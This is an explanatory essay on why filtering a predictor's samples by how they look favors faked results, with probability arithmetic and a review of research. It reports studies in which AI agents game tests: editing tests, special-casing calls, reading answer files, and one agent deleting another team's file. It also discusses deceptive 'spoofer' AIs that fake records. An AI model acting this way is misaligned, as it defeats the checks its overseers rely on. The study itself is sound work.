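# How picking a predictor's best-looking samples favors faked results

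## Predictors, records and selection

A predictor is a model trained to give the probability of what a record will show, given other records. A record is an observer's or instrument's report of an outcome, such as camera footage, a test log or a published article, as opposed to the outcome itself. Large language models are predictors of text, because most of their training consists of guessing the next piece of text in documents collected from the internet. Video models do much the same with footage. Anyone with a predictor can also draw samples from it. Each sample is an invented record of the kind that the training data would lead one to expect.

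People usually draw many samples from a predictor and keep the ones that look successful, such as a program that passes its tests. The base distribution is the distribution they draw from before any selection, and the evaluator is whatever judges the samples (a person, a test suite or another model). Some robot planners already select this way. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies a setup in which a video model generates footage of what each candidate action would lead to, and the planner picks the action whose footage ends nearest the goal. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes several systems that score imagined futures, and warns that a realistic-looking future may not be feasible.

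When people select a predictor's samples by how they look, some of the samples they keep are real successes. Others are fakes, in which something made the record look good even though the actual outcome was bad. Whether stricter selection raises the share of fakes depends on how people select and where the fakes come from.

### The world and the camera

Much of the argument about faked records starts from the account of predictors in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a study of how one might use such models safely. The paper describes a predictor as having internal hidden states that correspond to aspects of the world, and a model of a "camera", meaning any process that turns some of those aspects into data. The predictor predicts only the camera's output, but a good one still has to model much that the camera never catches, because any part of the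 world may later affect the picture, as an unseen wall holding up the camera would if it fell.

For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turns events into training data. People write about what happened, some of that writing reaches the internet, and a company scrapes it, filters it and splits it into the word fragments that the model processes.

The predictor also infers backward, from data to the hidden states that would most probably have produced them, and then uses those states to predict the next data. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with buried treasure. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground today, so a condition on a later record changes what the predictor infers about earlier times. The inference depends on what else the training data contained. Suppose the records show Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco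 Bay Area. A model with little data on him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model whose data include his childhood in the Bay Area would need another explanation, and might infer an earthquake. When a record is unlikely, the predictor infers whichever cause is least unlikely, and that cause can be strange.

The network of hidden states is a way of thinking about predictors, and nobody has shown that language models contain one. Hubinger and colleagues list rival descriptions, including a loose collection of heuristics and an agent with its own aims, and they are unsure how well their picture fits models fine-tuned on human feedback. The arithmetic of selection requires only a distribution to draw from and a test to apply, so it holds whatever goes on inside the model. The picture of hidden states matters for claims about what kind of world a sample comes from.

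### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard example of a record that does not match the facts. A diamond lies in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery too complicated for its owner to operate. A predictor takes the footage so far from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions for the machinery, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge some of the predicted footage, and a model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and executes one whose predicted footage looks good.

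The predicted footage may show a diamond because the diamond is there, but the search selects action sequences by the footage alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that the selected sequence might instead have replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. In Hubinger and colleagues' version, a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, and the image matches that of an undisturbed vault. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* adds a robber quick enough to make the swap between two frames of video. All these cases produce the same pixels, so nobody can tell them apart by studying the predicted footage.

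The predictor forecasts the footage correctly in all of these cases, and Christiano and colleagues argue that it could hardly do so without some internal representation of the tampering. That information never reaches the output. More cameras would help, since a thief would have to fool all of them at once. Christiano and colleagues favor many independent sensors but decline to rely on them, because a powerful enough search over complicated plans may find one that defeats every sensor. They would also rather avoid having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault itself.

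### Conditioning on observations

Conditioning a predictor means asking what is probable given that something is true. The vault's owner would like to condition on the diamond being inside, but can only condition on the camera showing a diamond inside, which Hubinger and colleagues call an observation conditional. They reason that all the training data came through the camera, so a user can specify only the kinds of things that appear in that data. The user can condition on facts about the world only indirectly, to the extent that the requested observations imply them.

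Labeling the training data does not remove the limit. Suppose every training document carries its web address and date, and a user asks for an article from a trustworthy address. The address is another record that someone could have faked or entered wrongly. Adding more records narrows the possibilities. Hubinger and colleagues suggest ruling out jokes and fiction by asking for a textbook that stays online for several days, did not first appear on April 1, and comes with cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers in the field. These conditions would rule out most jokes but would be less effective against someone able to forge all the records.

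They also give a small demonstration with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model of that period. Prompted with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), the model wrote that no single solution exists. When the title began with "ARC Technical Report", after the Alignment Research Center, the model produced a document that claimed a full solution. The longer title made a claim of success more probable, but it did not directly affect whether the document contained the model's best attempt at a solution.

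Researchers have looked for ways to query the hidden states themselves, the problem Christiano and colleagues named in their title. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the model's behavior can guarantee honest answers, even when all the feedback is correct. Developers cannot base feedback directly on variables that are hidden from them, so a model that gives the answers people would judge true can do as well in training as one that reports the hidden state. Their running example is an automated weather reporter. When the station's wind gauge jams, it shows "no wind" whatever the weather, so asking what the gauge shows is different from asking whether the wind is blowing.

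*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the training data instead, by marking each statement either as a claim that someone made or as a statement about the world. Most ordinary text would be marked as claims. A user could then ask for the probability of *x* as well as the probability that somebody asserts *x*. This is the most direct answer so far to the limit on conditioning, but the paper specifies only what the marking must achieve and gives no finished algorithm. Friedl and colleagues take their results to cover systems of this general type. Users of ordinary language and video models still have to work with the observation conditional.

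### Choosing afterwards is also conditioning

A user who wants a good result can write a prompt that describes one, or draw samples until one looks good. Both methods condition the model, and the second is called rejection sampling.

*Conditioning*, a chapter of an online textbook on probabilistic models, explains the method with an example equivalent to flipping three coins. A program flips the coins and counts the heads. To learn how the first coin probably landed when the total is three, one can run the program many times, discard every run with a different total, and look at the first coin in the remaining runs. It is always heads, because a total of three requires three heads. If the condition is a total of at least two, the first coin is usually heads. The share of kept runs with a given feature is the number of runs that have the feature and meet the condition, divided by the number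 that meet the condition. In the long run, this ratio is the conditional probability by definition.

If a language model replaces the coins and the evaluator's approval replaces the total, the samples that are kept follow the base distribution conditioned on that approval. Approval is a record, so the filter imposes an observation conditional just as a prompt does. Someone who distrusts prompts that demand spectacular results might ask for something modest and keep only the spectacular outputs, but this selection imposes the same kind of condition.

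Prompting and filtering can give somewhat different results, because a prompt fixes some words in advance while a filter judges the finished sample, and there may be no prompt that picks out exactly the samples the filter would pass. They also differ in how much sampling they require. With rejection sampling, the average number of samples needed to get one that passes is one divided by the probability of passing, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that there is no guarantee of how many samples must be rejected before the first acceptable one. *Generating event descriptions under syntactic and semantic constraints* (2024) presents putting the constraints in the prompt as one way to avoid this inefficiency.

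*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out that probabilistic conditioning is the only method that preserves the relative probabilities of everything that satisfies the condition. If one passing sample was twice as likely as another before the filter, it is still twice as likely afterwards. This property determines how a pass-or-fail test affects the share of fakes.

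Developers also use a related method in training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a procedure, also called rejection sampling, that scores a model's answers with a reward model (a second model that estimates their quality) and then trains the original model on the top-scoring ones. Whether an answer is kept depends on how the other answers score, not on a fixed pass mark, so this procedure is not exactly equivalent to conditioning.

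### Real successes, fakes and visible failures

Each sample falls into one of three groups. A genuine success passes the test and is what the user wanted, while a fake success passes but is not what the user wanted. A visible failure does not pass, so the filter removes it. Visible failures include any good work that the test wrongly rejects.

An unselected sample has probability *g* of being a genuine success, *f* of being a fake success, and 1 − *f* − *g* of failing the test. Both *f* and *g* depend on the base distribution and the test. For example, adding a second camera to the vault lowers *f*, because some tricks that get past one camera will not get past two, but it may leave *g* unchanged. Counting how often samples pass gives only the sum of *f* and *g*. Separating them requires finding out what really happened in at least some cases.

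Fakes can arise in two ways. In the first, the predictor accurately predicts a record that someone in the predicted world falsified. For example, a restaurant cook is supposed to log the refrigerator's temperature every morning, but on busy days writes down 4 °C without looking at the thermometer. A predictor trained on such logs, and conditioned on a month of perfect readings, may well produce the log of a kitchen like this one. The output is a good prediction of what logs look like, but the cook made up some of the readings, and the log may show no sign of this. The vault with a screen in front of its camera is the same kind of case, with higher stakes.

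The other kind of fake is a counterfeit artifact, where the sample is itself the thing the user asked for but only seems to do what it should. For example, a pupil might hand in algebra homework whose last line matches the answer at the back of the book, even though the steps don't lead to it. A program that returns the values its tests check for without computing them is another example. The fault is in the sample, so a teacher who reads the steps can find it. That makes counterfeit artifacts much easier to study, and most experiments on selection concern them. The argument about spoofers, agents in the predicted world who can make the records show whatever the user requests, concerns falsified records.

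A predictor can also be wrong when nobody in the predicted scene has falsified anything. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examined Cosmos Policy, a robot model that predicts video, on 231 attempts that had failed in reality. The released model's predicted video was too optimistic in 58% of them, and a repaired version's was still too optimistic in 45%. Such samples count toward *f*, since they pass without being real successes. Better training data can make these errors rarer, but a more accurate predictor will reproduce falsified records more faithfully.

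Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people select on it. The law alone can't be used to predict how far the two will diverge, because that depends on how the selection works in each case.

In *Video Language Planning*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2023) found both the benefit and the drift in one system. Their planner generates many short videos of what a robot might do next and keeps the one that a vision-language model scores as closest to the goal. On a simulated task of pushing blocks into a line, this scoring raised the share of video plans that completed the task from 8% to 66%. People judged completion by watching the generated videos, so these percentages too describe records, although the planner also improved success when robots carried out the plans. Without a safeguard, the search could also select videos in which an object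 had teleported to the right place, or in which the last frame hid the part of the scene that had gone wrong. To counter this, Du and colleagues discarded any video that raised the score above a fixed threshold, deliberately rejecting some of the best-looking candidates.

Kim and colleagues give the same warning about current video planners. Scoring more candidate actions can improve a plan, but it also makes the planner more likely to pick an action because the model overrated it, especially if such actions are rare in the training data. In one of their examples, a sharp, convincing video shows the tip of a robot arm reaching its target, but the action fails in the simulator. A visibly blurred video of the same scene, from a model they had corrected, led the planner to the best available action.

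## Filtering samples by a pass-or-fail test

A pass-or-fail test accepts a share *f* + *g* of all samples, where *g* is the share of genuine successes and *f* the share of fakes. Fakes therefore make up *f*/(*f* + *g*) of the accepted samples.

Suppose one sample in 1,000 is a fake that passes (*f* = 0.001). If one sample in 100 is a genuine success (*g* = 0.01), then on average ten genuine successes and one fake pass out of every 1,000 samples, so fakes make up 9% of what the user accepts. If only one sample in 10,000 is a genuine success (*g* = 0.0001), then 10,000 samples contain about ten fakes and one genuine success, and fakes make up 91%. Fakes are equally rare before selection in both cases, but their share of the accepted samples is higher in the second because genuine successes are 100 times rarer.

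The same problem occurs in screening for rare diseases, where even a fairly accurate test can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a test accepts every good sample and 1% of the bad ones. Bad samples then make up about 1% of the accepted ones if half of all samples are good, about half if one in a hundred is good, and about 91% if one in a thousand is good.

Making a test stricter can therefore help or hurt. In the earlier example, a pupil copied an algebra answer from the back of the book. If the teacher sets harder problems, fewer pupils solve them but copying stays as easy, so copies make up a larger share of the right answers. If the teacher starts reading the working, most copies fail and few real solutions do, so the share falls. A stricter test lowers the share of fakes only if it cuts *f* by a larger proportion than *g*.

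### More tries at the same task

Most users stop at the first sample that passes. For a user to end up with a fake on try *k*, the first *k* − 1 samples must all fail and the next must be a fake, which has probability (1 − *f* − *g*)ᵏ⁻¹ × *f*. Adding this up over *n* tries gives the chance that the user ends up with a fake:

[1 − (1 − *f* − *g*)ⁿ] × *f*/(*f* + *g*)

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one sample passes within *n* tries, and it approaches 1 as *n* grows. The other part is the share of fakes among accepted samples, which does not depend on *n*.

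With *f* = 0.001 and *g* = 0.01, a user who makes one try gets a fake 0.1% of the time and a genuine success 1% of the time. With up to 100 tries these figures are 6.1% and 60.8%, and with up to 1,000 they are 9.1% and 90.9%. More tries make a fake more likely only because they make getting any passing sample more likely, and genuine successes remain ten times as likely as fakes. The filter multiplies the probability of every passing sample by the same factor, 1/(*f* + *g*), which is about 91 here, and extra tries do not raise it. Ranking samples by score has no such fixed limit, because a higher-scoring sample may always turn up.

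The result is similar if fakes do harm. Suppose a genuine success is worth 1 and a fake is worth −*C*. The expected value of *n* tries is the chance that something passes, multiplied by (*g* − *Cf*)/(*f* + *g*). If *g* is larger than *Cf*, every extra try is worth making, ignoring the resources sampling uses. If *g* is smaller, the user should never start. With the numbers above, sampling is worthwhile as long as a fake does less than ten times as much harm as a success does good. On a single task with known *f* and *g*, it never makes sense to try a few times and then give up.

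All this assumes that the tries are independent and that *f* and *g* stay the same. Teams of AI agents that read each other's work can break this assumption, as Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, a set of 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In a team like this, *f* rises as the work goes on, so later passes are more likely to be fakes than the formula predicts.

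### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) contains an early form of the argument. It describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If someone sets it to accept only heads and then flips a coin, the coin comes up heads. The device is a filter whose samples are possible futures, and it has no mind or goals.

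In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their mother trapped inside. The device doesn't understand English, so the user picks out the mother's body with its scanner and asks for futures in which she is far from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user adds a condition ruling out explosions, the mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Each added condition rules out only some of the unwanted ways of getting her out.

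The device also has an emergency button for users who regret their wish, and it strongly avoids futures in which someone presses the button. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them. A future in which the user cannot press the button passes this test just as well as one in which the user is happy.

Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe with such a device, but the arithmetic of filtering supports a weaker conclusion. If the only condition is that the mother gets out, the device returns rescues and disasters in proportion to how probable they already were. Suppose firefighters had a 1 in 20 chance of bringing her out alive, and an explosion had a 1 in 1,000 chance of throwing her out. The device would then return the explosion about 2% of the time. If the roads were blocked and the chance of a rescue were 1 in 100,000, it would return the explosion about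 99% of the time. The risk to Yudkowsky's user is higher than under a pass-or-fail condition because the wish favors outcomes that move the mother farther away, and an explosion would throw her farther than firefighters would carry her.

The device also breaks down if the user asks for something too unlikely. A breakdown ends the resetting without granting the wish, so it can happen instead of the wish, just as a fake can happen instead of a genuine success. This rarely matters when the wish is likely to come true, but when the wish is less likely than a breakdown, the device usually breaks down.

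In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay is about how much information it takes to specify human values, and that it was never meant to show that a very capable AI would fail to understand them.

### Easy and hard tasks together

Across a mixture of tasks, extra tries change the share of fakes among accepted samples, because easy tasks produce a passing sample early and most of the later tries go to the hard ones. On a single task with known *f* and *g*, the share stays the same however many tries are made.

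Suppose a user has 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. On an easy task, half of all samples are genuine successes (*g* = 0.5) and 1% are fakes (*f* = 0.01). On a hard task, 1% are still fakes, but only 0.1% are genuine successes (*g* = 0.001). The user samples each task until something passes or the tries run out. The average results are as follows.

| Tries allowed per task | Genuine answers accepted | Fakes accepted | Share of fakes |
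|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 99 | 11 | 10% |
| 100 | 104 | 63 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 107 | 93 | 46% |

After one try, nearly all the accepted answers come from easy tasks. By the tenth try, almost all the easy tasks are finished. Going from 10 tries to 1,000 adds about 8 genuine answers and about 80 fakes, because ten out of eleven passing samples on a hard task are fakes. The overall share of fakes then levels off at about 46%, midway between 2% on the easy tasks and 91% on the hard ones.

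When some tasks are easy and others are hard, it can make sense to limit the number of tries. If a fake does as much harm as a genuine answer does good, the user in this example does best with six tries per task. By then nearly every easy task has an answer, and few of the hard ones have produced a fake.

The same reasoning applies to a single task if the user doesn't know how hard it is. Every failed sample is evidence that the task is hard, so a pass on the first try deserves more trust than a pass on the three-hundredth.

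The example assumes that fakes are equally common on easy and hard tasks. They may well be rarer on hard tasks, since a convincing fake can also take skill. But genuine successes are 500 times rarer on the hard tasks in this example, so fakes would also have to be 500 times rarer to keep their share of passing samples from rising.

### Programs that pass their tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured these effects in computer code. They used HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises that come with unit tests (small automatic checks of what a program does). They collected 200 programs per exercise from each of several models, including GPT-4o, the Llama 3.1 family and older, weaker models such as Code Llama 7B. For one weak model they collected 1,000. They used HumanEval's own tests as the filter and an extended set, HumanEval+,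 as a hidden check. Any program that passed the filter but failed the hidden check counted as a false positive. They assumed that programs passing both sets were correct, so they may have undercounted the false positives.

Most of the fakes examined by hand were ordinary mistakes that the original tests missed. They count as fakes here because the term doesn't require intent to deceive. One exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded each number down to a whole number. It passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers, and it failed when the extended tests included decimals. Other programs mishandled an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

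On 70 of the 150 exercises in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were fakes. This limits how much repeated sampling can help a weak model, because even with unlimited tries, its accuracy can't exceed the share of its accepted programs that are correct. For many of the weaker models, that limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern on MBPP, another set of simple programming exercises, using 50 samples per task.

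They then asked how many tries a user should allow. A correct program earned 1 point, a false positive lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and finding nothing earned 0. They shuffled the stored programs 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every limit up to 200 tries. Although they deducted no points for sampling, the best limit was often below 10. When a false positive lost 4 points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models compared, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to try at all.

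The best limit is five because the tasks are mixed. With a single task under these conditions, a user should either keep going or never start. But any given model nearly always solves or nearly always fails most HumanEval exercises. The easy exercises drop out after a few tries, and the false positive rate then climbs.

Stroebl and colleagues also built a mathematical model of this, using numbers measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and Llama solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. These figures imply that about 16% of the programs accepted on the first try are fakes, meaning incorrect programs that pass. If the first program fails the tests, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. Among programs accepted on the third try, fakes outnumber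 correct programs.

The best limit varied considerably between models. The false positive rate climbed steeply with more tries for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, so many more tries could be worthwhile with those models if accepting a fake did little harm. The researchers could not explain the difference. People wrote the tests they used, but many users now rely on tests written by a language model, which may have different gaps. An evaluator that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a proof checker, would make *f* zero and remove the ceiling.

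### Right answers from faulty reasoning

In mathematics, the usual filter compares a model's final answer with an answer key. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read the reasoning behind answers that passed. They counted a solution as a false positive if its final answer was right but its reasoning skipped essential steps, made unjustified assumptions or contained a serious error. They tested general models from the Llama 3 family and specialized models from the Qwen2.5-Math family on three problem sets, ranging from school competitions to olympiads.

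One of the published examples closely resembles the pupil's homework. Llama 3.1 70B answered a competition problem about overlapping sets with seven numbered steps. The steps described counting the pairs, deriving a formula, simplifying it and computing a ratio, but none contained any calculation. The solution ended with the correct answer, 245.

Wang and colleagues found false positives with every method of sampling and selection they tried. Accuracy rose as they drew more samples, whether they judged it by the answer key or by reading the working, but the gap between the two measures persisted. For the largest Qwen model, the share of false positives among right answers was higher on harder problems. The formula predicts this if sound solutions become scarce faster than lucky or poorly argued ones.

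Most of the methods studied ranked samples by score, but one measure works like a filter, counting a problem as solved if any sample has the right final answer. When solutions were graded by the answer key, this measure gave much higher accuracy than picking the sample that a reward model scored highest. The advantage was considerably smaller when people checked the working, because many of the extra right answers came from faulty solutions.

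Such a solution is a genuine success for someone who needs only the number 245, but a fake for someone who wants a proof or plans to train another model on the reasoning. More capable models did not always produce fewer fakes. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower false positive rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. The evidence is fairly narrow, since reading solutions by hand is slow and the study used only about 100 problems from each set. The study also left out the newer models that reason at length before answering.

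### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured *f* alone by building tasks on which *g* is zero. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. In some versions one expected result was wrong. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 where the instructions imply 2. In others the tests required two incompatible results. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a faulty test. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass was fake.

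When the task was to repair a real software project, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks whose tests expected one wrong result and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of shorter, self-contained problems whose tests expected one wrong result. Some agents edited the tests, while others passed without changing them. GPT-5 got past one pair of contradictory tests with an object that counted as equal to any piece of text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a program that counted how often the test had called it and gave a different answer the second time.

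The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On self-contained problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with strict ones, though OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33% of them with the strict version. Zhong and colleagues also let agents flag a task for human attention and stop, which produces a visible failure where the agent might otherwise have faked a solution. On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, this option lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

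The 76% rate was measured on impossible tasks, so it can't be applied to ordinary runs, where an agent that finds a real solution can submit it instead of cheating. When the researchers let agents resubmit after seeing which tests had failed, average cheating across models on the contradictory repair tasks rose from 33% to 38%. They suggest that agents may be more inclined to cheat once honest attempts have failed. If so, *f* is higher where *g* is low, and hard tasks produce an even larger share of fakes than in the example with 200 tasks.

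However, Zhong and colleagues also found that agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy. They suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated project before it can cheat on it. So *f* probably falls somewhat with difficulty, but the study does not show it falling nearly as fast as *g* would have to fall for a task to become truly hard.

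### How often current models cheat

For ordinary tasks, where honest success is possible, someone has to inspect the runs that passed to tell which were honest. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports such an audit of 22 models on a set of cybersecurity challenges. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the challenge honestly only 26.1% of the time. That makes *g* about 0.26 and *f* about 0.15, so cheating accounted for 37% of all passes. Some models looked up published solutions on the internet, and others read the answer from the test system's files. With explicit warnings, the models cheated much less, but eight still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more than they did without the warnings.

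The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

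These rates are not exactly *f*, because they include runs in which the agent cheated but failed the test, and they leave out honest mistakes that happened to pass, like the program that rounded its numbers. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers agents that reach the goal by crossing a boundary. In an example that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This did free the space, so whether it was a fake success depends on whether the user's goal included leaving other people's files alone.

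The share of fakes among accepted results depends on how often the model succeeds honestly as well as on *f*, so even an exact value of *f* would not be enough to calculate it. If *f* were 0.8%, fakes would make up 1.6% of accepted results on tasks the model solves honestly half the time, but 89% on tasks it solves honestly once in a thousand tries. The success rate matters less at the high end of the range, because the share of fakes among accepted results can never be lower than *f*. If *f* were 62.8%, most accepted results would be fakes however easy the tasks were.

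## When something in the predicted world can fake the record

A cook who makes up refrigerator readings probably can't also fake a laboratory's bacteria counts, so requiring both will catch some dishonest kitchens. A spoofer can fake every record the user asks for, so a stricter test reduces how many genuine successes pass but not how many fakes do.

The usual example of a spoofer is a very capable AI with harmful aims. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (james.lucassen and evhub, the forum name of Evan Hubinger, 2022) analyzes a plan that such an AI could ruin. Users of a future predictor write fake press statements and news articles about a sudden worldwide effort to solve AI alignment. They then add the title of a research overview and have the predictor write the rest, hoping to copy the research in it. But the predictor may assign such a low probability to the sudden effort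 that an AI behind the articles becomes the more likely explanation. The overview is then a prediction of what that AI would write.

According to the essay, an AI that had already taken over its world might still fake research because it suspects that people in other worlds, where it doesn't exist, are predicting worlds like its own and copying the results. By planting its own code in the research, it could gain influence in those worlds while giving up little. This matters even if no such AI exists, as long as the predictor gives some probability to a world that contains one.

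### The odds rule

Let *m* be the probability that the predictor gives to a spoofer before any condition, and let *x* be the probability that the requested record would appear without one. james.lucassen and evhub assume that the spoofer knows what users will ask for and produces it with a probability of about 1. A world with a spoofer is then 1/*x* times as likely to show the record as a world without one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a spoofer after conditioning are:

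*m*/(1 − *m*) × 1/*x*

Suppose *m* is 0.001 and the user draws a million samples. About 1,000 of them contain a spoofer, and all of those show the record. If *x* is 0.1, about 99,900 of the other samples show it too, so 1% of the samples the user keeps contain a spoofer. If *x* is 0.001, only 999 of the others show it, and the share is 50%. If *x* is 0.00001, about ten of the others show it, and the share is 99%.

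If every record that appears without a spoofer is genuine, this is the formula for a pass-or-fail filter with *f* = *m* and *g* = (1 − *m*)*x*. A more demanding request lowers *g* but can't lower *f*.

### The least likely condition worth using

When *x* is about equal to *m*, about half of the samples that meet the condition come from spoofers. When the condition is less likely than that, most of them do. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a limit on how unlikely a condition can safely be, set by the probability the predictor gives to a superintelligent AI already existing.

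They looked for conditions that would make such an AI less likely. A user could ask for a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or one in which alignment researchers survive a nuclear war and keep working. These conditions would reduce the chance that someone builds a dangerous AI later, but they don't help against one that already exists, since it could fake the reports of the disaster too.

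Changing the training data could lower the floor. A predictor trained only on older data would give less probability to a hidden superintelligence, but it would also have less information to predict from. james.lucassen and evhub say that removing the documents that make such an AI seem likely has the same drawback. Hubinger and colleagues describe a second floor that older data would not lower. A predictor may give some probability to the possibility that its training data came from a simulation, whose operators could make any observation appear.

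### Conditioning compared with acting

Someone with a plan can carry it out, or can ask the predictor for a world in which the plan succeeded and copy the result. Let *c* be the plan's chance of success in reality and *n* = 1 − *m* the predictor's probability of no spoofer. Among samples in which the plan appears to succeed, the share without a spoofer is:

*nc*/(*nc* + 1 − *n*)

This is greater than *c* when *n* > *nc* + 1 − *n*, which rearranges to *n* > 1/(2 − *c*). Conditioning is therefore better when *n* is above 50% for a plan that will almost certainly fail, above 67% for a plan with an even chance of working, and above 91% for one with a 90% chance. In 2022, james.lucassen and evhub thought that conditioning would probably be better, because good plans were scarce and a hidden superintelligence was unlikely.

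The comparison seems to contradict the floor. If *m* and *c* are both 0.001, half of the results come from a spoofer, yet conditioning succeeds 50% of the time and acting only 0.1%. This happens because the comparison treats a failed plan as just as bad as a spoofer's output. That suits the intended case, in which failing to solve alignment in time is itself a catastrophe. But suppose a success is worth 1, a failed plan is worth 0 and a spoofer's output does *C* units of harm. When *c* and *m* are small, conditioning then beats acting only if *c* is greater than about *C* × *m*. If a spoofer's output does as much harm as a success does good, this limit is the same as the floor.

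james.lucassen and evhub also give a limit for users who have some other way to succeed. The condition's probability should never be lower than the odds of a spoofer multiplied by the odds of success by the other route. With *m* at 0.001 and an alternative that works three times out of four, the limit is about 0.003. They advise staying well above it, because it depends on forecasts that nobody can make precisely.

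The comparison assumes that a genuine result is enough for success and that the user's own world has no spoofer. It also leaves out some practical differences between carrying out a plan and using it as a condition. A plan that would solve the research problem but ruin any chance of using the solution is useless in reality, but it could work well as a condition because the user only needs the written solution. A plan whose main benefit is a political agreement may be useful in reality but not as a condition, because the user gets only text from the predicted world.

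### How a good document can point to a bad author

Hubinger and colleagues apply this reasoning to a request for a full solution to the alignment problem, published one year from now. Human researchers are very unlikely to produce one by then, so the predictor's output depends on how it weighs other unlikely explanations for the document. One is that a deceptive AI wrote it to manipulate readers, which would only require something that looked like a solution. The predictor's imitation of such an AI could be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent, just as a person trying their best to write what that AI would write is a poor source of advice.

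They compare this with chess, where an exceptionally strong game in 1990 almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong one almost certainly came from a computer. As AI improves, asking for excellent work increasingly means asking for work by an AI.

Researchers found a small sign of this in text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model. It wrote a bland article about the future of AI that ended with a statement that an AI had written it. When they asked for the author's name at the top of the article, the model gave "Sophia" instead. The model had gone through further training, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

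The chess comparison supports only part of the argument. A computer's chess game is still a good chess game, so an AI author doesn't make a document fake. The argument also works only if powerful AIs are often malign in the predictor's model of the world. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the future is therefore safe if AI was going to turn out well anyway and dangerous if it wasn't, so the method adds little safety without a further safeguard. Allowing more time doesn't clearly help. A solution is more likely within ten years than within one, but the predicted world also has longer to build a malign AI.

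The training data doesn't need to contain examples of such an AI, because the predictor only has to assign some probability to one existing. Hubinger's 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes a related prediction about the characters models adopt in training. Weak models imitate a superintelligence badly, so training favors characters based on fiction about AI. In more capable models, training may favor the model's guess at how a real superintelligence would behave.

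### Explanations without a villain

A document called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" might be an April Fools' joke or part of a novel. The predictor might also treat it as a prompt, because its training data include prompts that people wrote for language models. An implausible news report is more likely to be part of a prompt than to be true, so the predictor may continue it with more prompt text. Hubinger and colleagues consider these problems minor. Such problems make the output useless more often than dangerous, and companies have commercial reasons to solve them.

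These explanations are alternatives to the spoofer. In the example below, the user asks for a solution to alignment and then adds conditions that exclude nearly all jokes, stories and prompts.

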